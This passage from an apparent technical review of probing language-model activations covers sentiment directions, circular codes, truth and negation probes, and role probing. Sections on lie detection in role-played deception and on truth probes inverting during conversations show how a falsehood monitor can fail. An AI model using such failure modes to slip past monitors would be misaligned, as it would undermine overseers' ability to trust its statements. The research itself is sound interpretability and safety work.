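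Nabi's probe scored 49% on random labels, which is about chance. This suggests that no test labels leaked into training, but any probe would fail to predict new labels drawn at random. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a more demanding check. They assign each word a random label and keep it the same in the test data, so a powerful enough probe can do well by memorising words. If a probe scores barely higher on the real task than on the control task, its real score is weak evidence about the model.

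A third control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Even an untrained network produces different activations for "awful" and "lovely", so a probe can learn which words are positive. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence that training the model made the property easier to read.

Researchers can also limit the probe's capacity by keeping it linear, penalising large weights or allowing it only a few directions. On Nabi's data, a probe using one direction did as well as one using all 1,024 dimensions. The probe is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by memorising, but this result doesn't address the problem with vocabulary.

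### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) conducted the most detailed early study of sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They generated short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and looked for a direction in the activations at the adjective. They studied GPT-2 Small and two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

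Five methods of finding a sentiment direction gave similar results in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Logistic regression and difference of means use the sentiment labels, while k-means clustering splits the activations into two groups without them. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, and distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction whose replacement has the largest effect on the model's output. The cosine similarity between any two of the resulting directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, and it was 0.99 for logistic regression and difference of means. None of the five had a cosine similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

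The direction also classified words it had not been fitted to. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, k-means clusters fitted to adjectives in GPT-2 Small classified verbs perfectly at nearly every layer. Accuracy was lower for adverbs in a different kind of sentence ("The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination"). It was 50% at the input layer, no better than guessing, and peaked at 84% at layer 6.

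A word's activation along the sentiment direction depends on context, such as negation, as well as on the word itself. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 such examples, and the sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78 to 100% of them, depending on the method used to find the direction.

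To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers removed it. They took one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, added the words "Review Sentiment:", and checked whether Pythia-2.8B rated "Positive" or "Negative" as more likely to come next. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then, at every token and every layer, they replaced the component along the DAS direction with its average value. Accuracy fell to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. On longer reviews from the Internet Movie Database, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

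Much of the sentiment information was at tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the drop from removing it at every token. When Tigges and colleagues instead replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average for commas, accuracy was 81%, so almost all of what the commas contributed to this task lay along that one direction. They call this use of neutral tokens the summarization motif, and they replicated their findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

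A second experiment used stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers swapped in information from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention patterns fixed. Swapping it at the phrases stating the preferences reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and swapping it at the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%. They then added irrelevant text after each preference. With 22 extra tokens, the full stops had 15% more influence than the phrases. A probe placed only on the emotional words would miss much of the information the model uses.

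The five directions were similar but had different effects. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real reviews with opposite sentiment and, at one layer of Pythia-1.4B, swapped only the activations' components along one direction. Swapping along the DAS direction reversed the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the logistic regression direction and 0.6% for a random one. DAS has an advantage in this test because it is trained to change the model's output. The researchers warn that it may overfit or push the activations outside their normal range, which is one reason they also report the simpler methods.

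### Sentiment in newer models

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) probed three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe on the last token's representation at layer 14 of the 8-billion-parameter model classified 95.3% of the Treebank reviews correctly. Non-linear probes did no better overall. The last token was often not the best input, and combining the mean, maximum and minimum of each vector entry over all the tokens raised the best score to 96.1%.

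For the smallest model, the best probe reached 94.5%, while asking the model for the sentiment directly gave 72.1%, so the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers. The probe figures are slightly inflated because they are the best of many combinations of layer, classifier and averaging method. Di Palma and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish six emotions. These did best in the earliest layers, probably because they relied mainly on individual words. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show which of this information the models use.

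Khan and colleagues did intervene, and their results suggest caution about the size of the effect in Pythia. They found eight emotion directions, including joy and disgust, that together span seven dimensions. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe restricted to these dimensions classified 88.7% of tweets correctly, compared with 53% for seven random dimensions and 91.7% for the full activation. Removing the emotion dimensions at one layer reduced the model's own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for seven random dimensions.

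However, removing the emotion dimensions also changed the activations about six times as much as the random removal did, measured by squared length. When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal down to match the random one, the extra loss was only 2.4 points, and 1.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

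Tigges and colleagues compared removing their sentiment direction with removing random ones, but did not match the size of the change, so some of the drop to 62% may come from a larger change to the activations. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Tigges and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and Khan and colleagues intervened at only one. Later layers could still recover the sentiment from what remained after the single-layer intervention.

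More than one direction carries sentiment. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) looked in 14 models for an axis of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is. In Qwen3-4B, a sentiment probe on the full activation had an AUC of 0.909, which is the probability that it ranks a random positive review above a random negative one. Removing the valence axis and retraining the probe lowered the AUC only to 0.907. A retrained probe can switch to other directions that carry the same information, but the later layers of a frozen model cannot. A model can therefore depend heavily on a direction even when removing it barely changes a retrained probe's performance.

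The same study found no usable valence axis in the Pythia models, where Tigges and colleagues had found a sentiment direction that affects the output. This result may depend on how the researchers constructed the axis.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the difference between a model's representations of a positive and a negative text lies along one direction. They had GPT-4o write matching positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant announcing a change of booking time clearly or badly, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average positive-minus-negative difference for each group of texts pointed in nearly the same direction, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But for an individual pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of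 the squared length of the difference.

These numbers are compatible because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Some of that variation must be incidental wording, but it was not all noise, since a simple classifier could identify the tone from it more accurately than with shuffled labels. These models have a shared sentiment direction, but it doesn't describe everything that changes when a text goes from positive to negative.

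Studies of emotion extend to larger models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated their valence findings in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. Gemma-4-E4B encoded valence in its early layers, while Apertus-8B developed this encoding gradually through its late layers, so the best layer to probe in one model may be a poor choice in another. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding emotion directions found by probes shifts the tone of the generated text.

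### Place, politics and plurals

Lee and colleagues catalogue linear representations of many other properties. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia. Their probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the layers. Kim and colleagues found a liberal-to-conservative direction in the intermediate layers of three models with 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues found a direction for the change from singular to plural nouns in the last layer of Llama 2, where the formula for predicting the next word already makes linear directions likely.

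A property can stay linearly readable while its direction changes. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version further trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. A new probe for each version separated reasoning from factual recall perfectly, but the two versions' difference-of-means directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. An existing probe may therefore stop working after further training, so it is worth checking before reuse.

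### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

Some properties do not lie along a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Lee and colleagues use this finding as their main counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

With the days numbered k = 0 to 6, an idealised version of such a code is

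day k = ( cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7) )

No single direction orders these points from Monday to Sunday, because the score along any direction rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other. But two weighted sums recover both coordinates, which together identify the day. A linear classifier can also detect a particular day. For Wednesday, it takes the inner product with Wednesday's own point, which is 1 for Wednesday and at most cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks it out. A property can therefore be linearly readable even when no single direction puts its values in order.

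Lee and colleagues' proposed definition of a linear representation allows a matrix W with several rows, so the circle of days satisfies it if the feature is the day or its two coordinates. The circle does not satisfy it if the feature is a single number that increases through the week. Some yes-or-no properties are not linearly readable either. A straight line can cut the circle into only two arcs, so a linear classifier can separate the weekend from the working week, but cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Calculating with days also requires more than a linear readout, because adding two angles uses the bilinear formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which multiplies the coordinates of one angle by those of the other.

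Kantamneni and Tegmark found a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition problems, in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple spiral would place the number n at

( n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10) )

up to a change of scale. The first coordinate gives the size of the number and the other two give its last digit. A linear map with three outputs recovers all of this, even though the points lie on a curve.

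The code that Csordás and colleagues found in GRUs, the small recurrent networks from the previous section, is a more serious counterexample. These networks encode a token's position in a list by magnitude, in concentric layers. Suppose, for illustration, that every letter has its own direction, and the network adds the first letter with strength 100, the second with strength 10 and the third with strength 1. For the list C, A, B, the strengths are 100 for C, 10 for A, 1 for B and 0 for every other letter. A threshold of 50 on the A direction is enough to tell whether A is first. No threshold on a weighted sum of the strengths can tell whether A is second, because the answer is yes when A's strength is 10 but no when it is 0, 1 or 100.

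A decoder can still read the list in order by repeatedly taking the strongest letter and subtracting it. A code like this would explain why linear probes on the list-reversing GRU were perfect for the first output token and got worse for later ones, although Zhang and McCoy did not test this explanation.

### Readability and tests of use

A dash in the fifth column of the table below marks properties from Lee and colleagues' catalogue, which records the form of each representation but not whether the model uses it.

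| Property | Model | Location | Result | Test of use by the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Pythia-2.8B | All tokens and layers | One direction, similar across five methods | Yes: removal cut accuracy from 100% to 62% | Tigges and colleagues |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token, layer 14 | 95.3% accuracy | No | Di Palma and colleagues |
| Sentiment, from emotion directions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average over tokens, layer 14 | 88.7% accuracy on tweets | Yes: size-matched removal cost 2.4 points more than random | Khan and colleagues |
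| Reasoning or factual recall | Qwen3-0.6B | Last prompt token, layer 18 | 99.75% accuracy; word frequencies alone gave 96% | No | Nabi |
| Latitude, longitude, release date | Llama 2, Pythia | Levels off about halfway through the layers | Linear | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Liberal or conservative | Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna (7B) | Intermediate layers | Linear | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Singular or plural | Llama 2 7B | Last layer | Linear | – | Lee and colleagues |
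| Day of the week, month | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B | Intermediate layers | Circle, readable with two directions | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Numbers in addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Numbers in two-digit sums | Spiral, readable with several directions | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Position in a list | GRU | Recurrent state | Magnitude, only partly readable by a linear probe | – | Lee and colleagues |

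## Probing for truth and negation

Truth is harder to detect from wording than sentiment is. A film review usually contains words that indicate its sentiment, but "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Poland" are equally ordinary sentences, and only knowledge of geography distinguishes them. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value while leaving nearly every word in place. Early truth probes did well on statements without negation but worse when researchers tested them on negated ones.

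### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activation at the last token of each. Exactly one of the two versions is true. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

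(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. Because the two versions also differ in their last word, Burns and colleagues first split the activations into "Yes" and "No" groups and subtracted each group's average from its members.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In GPT-J, the only left-to-right model in the study, CCS reached 61.7%. Many of the questions were not about facts. Some, for example, asked whether a film review was positive, and the "true" version was the one with the right label. CCS sorts the versions into two groups without showing which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy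 on each test set, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 labeled true and false statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They used activations from Meta's OPT 6.7B to train a classifier, which was a small four-layer neural network rather than a linear probe. To check whether it generalized, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this classifier for Meta's LLaMA 30B, added a seventh dataset on capital cities, and got accuracies of 69 to 97% on topics left out of training.

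### What went wrong with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements in each negated set were true. These are the accuracies at three late layers:

| Test set | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
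| Negated facts | none | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | 550 about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | none | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | none | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | some scientific facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A score of 37% on a balanced test is more informative than 50%, because reversing all the classifier's answers would give 63%. The classifier had learned something related to truth, but the relationship reversed when a statement contained "not".

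CCS failed differently on the same model. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57% when the two versions were a statement and its negation. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one. Its loss is (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible, yet it is right only as often as the affirmative statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this pattern, with average outputs at the last layer of 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones.

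Subtracting the group averages largely prevents this for a strictly linear probe, because the average of w · a is then zero in both groups, so the average score before conversion to a probability is the same constant b for both. Those outputs, however, came from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann say that accuracy stayed low across the methods they tried. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even with a linear probe, once the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, CCS finds the next most prominent one, which need not be truth.

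Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of logical consistency would show that a probe tracks truth. A probe for "most people believe this" can give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, just as a probe for truth does. Labels don't fully settle this either, because "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed" fits a limited set of labelled statements as well as "true" does.

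### Statements and their negations across layers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built simpler datasets to find out which of these properties a probe had learned. One has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Bhopal is in India", and another has their negations. Others cover Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

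Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where in the prompt to look. They asked the model whether a statement was true or false, using two prompts that differed only in whether Chicago or Toronto "is in Canada". The answer changed when they copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt at any of three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token of the prompt. Activations at the name represent the city and those at the last token represent the answer, so they took the end of the statement, usually its full stop, as the likely place for a judgement about the whole statement. Tigges and colleagues found that punctuation plays the same role for sentiment. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model used punctuation this way for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

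In the 13-billion-parameter model, the relation between affirmative and negated statements changes from layer to layer. At layer 6, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are roughly at right angles around layers 11 and 12, and they line up by layer 15. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" behave similarly, even though they don't contain "not". Their directions are opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the largest model.

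Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models represent both truth and possibly a second feature, "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so training on statements together with their opposites should cancel it. This training did improve transfer to other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

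### Truth as a product of two facts

Write c = +1 if a city really is in the country named and −1 if it isn't, and let p be the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The truth value τ is their product:

| Statement | c | p | τ = c × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Poland | −1 | −1 | +1 |

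This is the same four-case pattern as for the colour of an Othello disc, so a linear probe can recover τ for all four kinds of statement only if the model has already combined c and p.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this formula to activations at the last token of each statement:

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, which covers one topic and one polarity, t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Since τ = cp and p² = 1, τp = c. So t_P shows whether the city and the country match, regardless of "not", and behaves exactly like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

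The formula explains how a probe can invert. For affirmative statements p = 1, so

a = μ + τ (t_G + t_P)

A difference-of-means probe trained only on these finds a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. For negated statements p = −1, and

a = μ + τ (t_G − t_P)

The probe's signal on a negated statement, measured from the average for its group, is then

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ ( |t_G|² − |t_P|² )

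If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.2, the signal on negated statements is τ × (1 − 1.44) = −0.44τ. True negated statements score −0.44 and false ones +0.44, so the probe ranks them backwards. On affirmative statements, if the two vectors are at right angles, the signal is τ × (1 + 1.44) = 2.44τ, and the problem doesn't show up in the training data. If t_P had length 0.8, the signal on negated statements would be +0.36τ, which is weak but has the right sign. If the two lengths were equal, the signal would be zero.

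With right angles, the cosine between the affirmative axis and the negated axis is

( |t_G|² − |t_P|² ) / ( |t_G|² + |t_P|² )

It is close to −1 when t_P is much longer than t_G, 0 when they are equally long, and close to +1 when t_G is much longer. We would expect the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw between layers 6 and 15 if the model first represents whether the city and country match, and later combines this with the "not".

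A probe can also fail because of its threshold. If the word "not" shifts μ along the probe's direction, every negated statement may land on the same side of the threshold, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set even when the ranking is correct. Such a shift can't by itself explain Levinstein and Herrmann's 37% accuracy. The formula doesn't strictly apply to their non-linear classifier, but an inverted signal is the natural explanation.

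### The repair

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in training, p averages zero among both the true and the false ones. The t_P terms cancel, the difference of means is 2t_G, and the probe's signal is

τ ( |t_G|² + p t_G · t_P )

This keeps the right sign for both polarities as long as t_G · t_P is small. Training on only a few negated statements isn't enough. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated statements about companies made up about 3% of the training set. A difference-of-means probe trained on that mixture would learn the direction t_G + 0.93 t_P, and in the example with lengths 1 and 1.2, its signal on negated statements would rise only from −0.44τ to about −0.34τ. Their more flexible classifier benefited more from the extra examples but still scored only 53 to 60% on negated facts.

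Bürger and colleagues tested the balanced version on the chat model of Llama 3 8B, at layer 12, leaving one topic out of training each time. Along t_G, true statements nearly always ranked above false ones for both polarities, with an AUC of 0.98 over all topics. Along t_P, the AUC was near one for affirmative statements and near zero for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements nearly always ranked above true ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

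They also built a classifier, TTPD, that classifies statements along t_G and uses a separate polarity direction to correct the threshold. It was 93.9% accurate on new topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.6%, so for statements of this kind the improvement comes more from the training data than from the classifier.

### Three meanings of "negation"

Whether a sentence contains the word "not" is almost a lexical question, and a program that only counted words could answer it. The answer is also easy to read from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found this by accident when their CCS probe separated affirmative from negated statements. TTPD also relies on it, using logistic regression on which statements are negated to find its polarity direction. A probe's success at this task is not evidence that the model has worked out the effect of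 the "not".

Whether "not" makes a statement true or false depends on the rest of the statement, and the general truth direction is direct evidence that models represent the result of this interaction linearly. There is less evidence that models use this representation. Marks and Tegmark made models relabel false statements as true by adding truth directions to the activations, but that test used affirmative statements about translations. Bürger and colleagues ran no interventions. Recent papers on the mechanism include *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) and *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). The second traces information flow and intervenes on a negation signal.

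Scope is a relation between the "not" and the part of the sentence that it applies to. These two sentences contain exactly the same words:

- It is not the case both that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Spain.
- It is the case both that Paris is not in France and that Rome is in Spain.

The first statement is true because "not" applies to the whole conjunction, one half of which is false. The second is false because "not" applies only to the claim about Paris. A probe that detected the "not" would give both the same result, as would one that multiplied a single overall match by a single polarity.

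None of the three studies of negated statements tests whether the scope of negation is linearly readable. Levinstein and Herrmann, Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues all negate the main verb of a simple statement, so "not" can apply to only one claim. The conjunctions in the last two studies join affirmative statements. A direct test would need pairs like the one above, with the facts balanced so that the position of "not" doesn't predict the answer.

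### How a truth direction could arise in training

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that a truth direction helps with prediction because false statements tend to occur together. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to write next that the Earth is flat.

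They looked for this pattern in news articles where annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of events were marked false. Two events from the same article were both marked false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so some of this clustering may come from articles that deny several things in a row rather than from articles that are wrong.

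Their toy model is a one-layer transformer trained on four-token sequences: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is correct can adjust how much it relies on memorized facts to predict the second attribute. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces its prediction error by the entropy of ρ, which is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used in their main experiments.

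The trained network detects a mismatch by subtraction. In a simplified account where every contribution has strength one, attention adds four terms to the running vector after reading the subject "France" and the attribute "Rome":

− France + Italy + (predict Paris) − (predict Rome)

Italy appears because it is the subject for which Rome would have been correct. With "Paris" in place of "Rome" the terms become

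− France + France + (predict Paris) − (predict Paris) = 0

A false pair thus adds a vector with squared length 4, and a true pair adds nothing. Length isn't a linear feature, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear classifier can separate true from false at the attribute's token. Normalisation makes the difference linear by dividing the vector by its length. If the vector also has a constant entry of 1, it stays at 1 after a true pair and shrinks to 1/√(1 + 4) ≈ 0.45 after a false one, so a threshold between the two values separates true from false. The vector is shorter before normalisation when the pair is true, which also makes the network's next prediction more confident. This is how the truth signal improves its predictions.

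The network memorises the correct attributes within a few training steps, but a linear separation between true and false appears only much later. "True" here means the attribute that usually follows the subject in training. Because the sequences contain no negation, the mechanism explains how a network could signal that a subject and an attribute match (c in the table above), but not how it would then multiply that signal by polarity.

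### Across topics and connectives

Bürger and colleagues removed differences due to topic and wording from the activations and found that the two main directions of variation accounted for over 60% of what remained. These directions nearly coincided with the two truth-related directions they had identified, t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97). In the raw activations, the same two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation, so little of that variation concerns whether the statement is true.

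When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions and trained new probes, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but the new probes failed on other topics. So a probe trained on one topic can rely on features specific to that topic, such as one that only marks correct pairs of cities and countries. This is why they used equal numbers of statements from each topic.

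A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, and worked on German translations with accuracy only a few points lower. The result for conjunctions and disjunctions doesn't show that the model computes "and" or "or", because adding the truth values of the two parts would produce the same separation. If the model only added +1 for each true part and −1 for each false part, a true conjunction would score 2 and a false one 0 or −2. A true disjunction would score 2 or 0, and a false one −2. Within each connective, every true sentence would score above every false one, giving a perfect AUC. The two connectives differ in truth value only when exactly one part is true. To show that the direction tracks the truth of the whole sentence, a probe would have to rank "either A or B" above "both A and B" for the same pair of this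 kind.

Bürger and colleagues also found signs of structure beyond t_G and t_P. After they removed these two directions, adding conjunctions to the training data restored some generalisation to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. They claim only that the space of truth directions has at least two dimensions.

### Over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They gave it balanced yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", followed by each possible answer in turn, and trained logistic regression on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure is a margin, the sum over questions of

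score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)

which turns negative when the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round.

In the first test, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After the instruction and two example exchanges, the margin on held-out science questions was negative. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues thought the probe might have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one.

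This resembles the problem with "not", except that the kind of day plays the role of polarity, and their remedy was similar. They retrained the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite days, so it had to find a direction unaffected by the instruction. Then they replayed two conversations written in advance. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

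The margin for general science questions stayed roughly constant throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative, so the answers the probe had first placed on the factual side moved to the other side. The experiments included the more extreme chakra conversation because the right answer to a question about machine consciousness is disputed. The results were similar when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation. A science-fiction story explicitly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The inversions appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as factuality became reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers.

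A truth probe can therefore pass a test on general facts in the middle of a conversation and still be wrong about the subject under discussion. A monitor meant to catch false statements needs to be right about that subject.

### Truth, plausibility and the speaker's stance

The simplest rival explanation for a truth direction is that it tracks how probable the text is. Truth and probability are hard to separate in affirmative statements. Marks and Tegmark found correlations of 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words between a statement's truth and the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model assigned to it. Negation reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns the highest probability to France after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false.

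Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on affirmative Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. Probes that do well on both affirmative and negated statements must therefore be reading something other than plausibility, though it could be common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

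It is less clear whether the direction tracks what is true or what the speaker says or believes. Bürger and colleagues had Llama 3 8B play 26 roles, each with and without a reason to lie. For example, an estate agent tells a buyer that a house has no insects, truthfully in one version and to hide termites in the other. TTPD, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The direction evidently doesn't just mark whatever the speaker asserts. But the lying agent has been told about the termites, so the direction could be marking what the character believes.

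Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar reading of their conversations, that representations adapt to the role the context suggests. The stable margin on science questions is consistent with this reading, because a chatbot that claims to be a god may still treat it as true that sound can't cross a vacuum. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) proposes a related test, which places affirmed or negated premises before a claim and checks whether the probe's outputs remain coherent. It argues that a probe with incoherent outputs has not revealed any judgement by the model.

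An earlier result seems to suggest that the direction CCS finds tracks what is true rather than what the speaker would call true. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The scoring rule weakens this evidence, because CCS is scored on whichever assignment of "true" and "false" fits better. A direction that had flipped for the whole test set, as Gemma's did on opposite day, would have received the same score.

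## Probing for who did what to whom

Agent and patient are harder to probe for than truth, because the probe must match nouns to roles rather than give the whole sentence a single label. Studies seem to contradict each other on whether linear methods can do this. Linear classifiers that predict whether two sentences have the same agent and patient mostly do only slightly better than chance, but linear probes that identify the subject and object of a sentence are almost always right.

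### Edge probes and structural probes

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing, a method for testing many kinds of linguistic relation. A classifier receives a model's vectors for two stretches of a sentence, such as "punched" and "the tiger", and predicts the relation between them. When the labels are roles such as agent and patient, the task is called semantic role labelling. Denning and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language model activations contain information about thematic roles. But the classifiers were small neural networks, so their success doesn't show that the information was linearly readable.

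Denning and colleagues object instead that the test sentences came from natural text, where the agent is usually easy to guess without grammar, as with the boy and the ball. They cite Mahowald and colleagues (2023), who found that grammatical cues to the subject are redundant in most simple clauses across languages. A classifier could therefore do well by learning which nouns tend to name the agent and which tend to name the thing acted on.

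Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, also from 2019, is the method behind the parse-tree distances in BERT mentioned earlier. It learns a matrix B such that

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the parse tree

where h_i is the activation at word i. In "the tiger punched the panther", each animal is one link from the verb and two links from the other animal. The distances are exactly the same in "the panther punched the tiger", so even a perfect structural probe can't distinguish the two. It recovers which words belong together but not which of the nouns is the subject.

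Knowing the subject would not settle the matter either, because a model has to combine word order with voice to identify the agent.

### Comparing whole sentence vectors

Denning and colleagues tested this combination with sentences in which either noun could plausibly be the agent. For their first experiment they wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each:

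| Variant | Words | Roles | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | near-synonyms | same | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | same | passive |
| The author saved the lawyer | same | reversed | active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | near-synonyms | reversed | passive |

They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They computed the cosine similarity between each variant's vector and the base sentence's vector. A few entries with very large values can dominate a cosine, so they first standardised every entry using its mean and spread over a large collection of English text.

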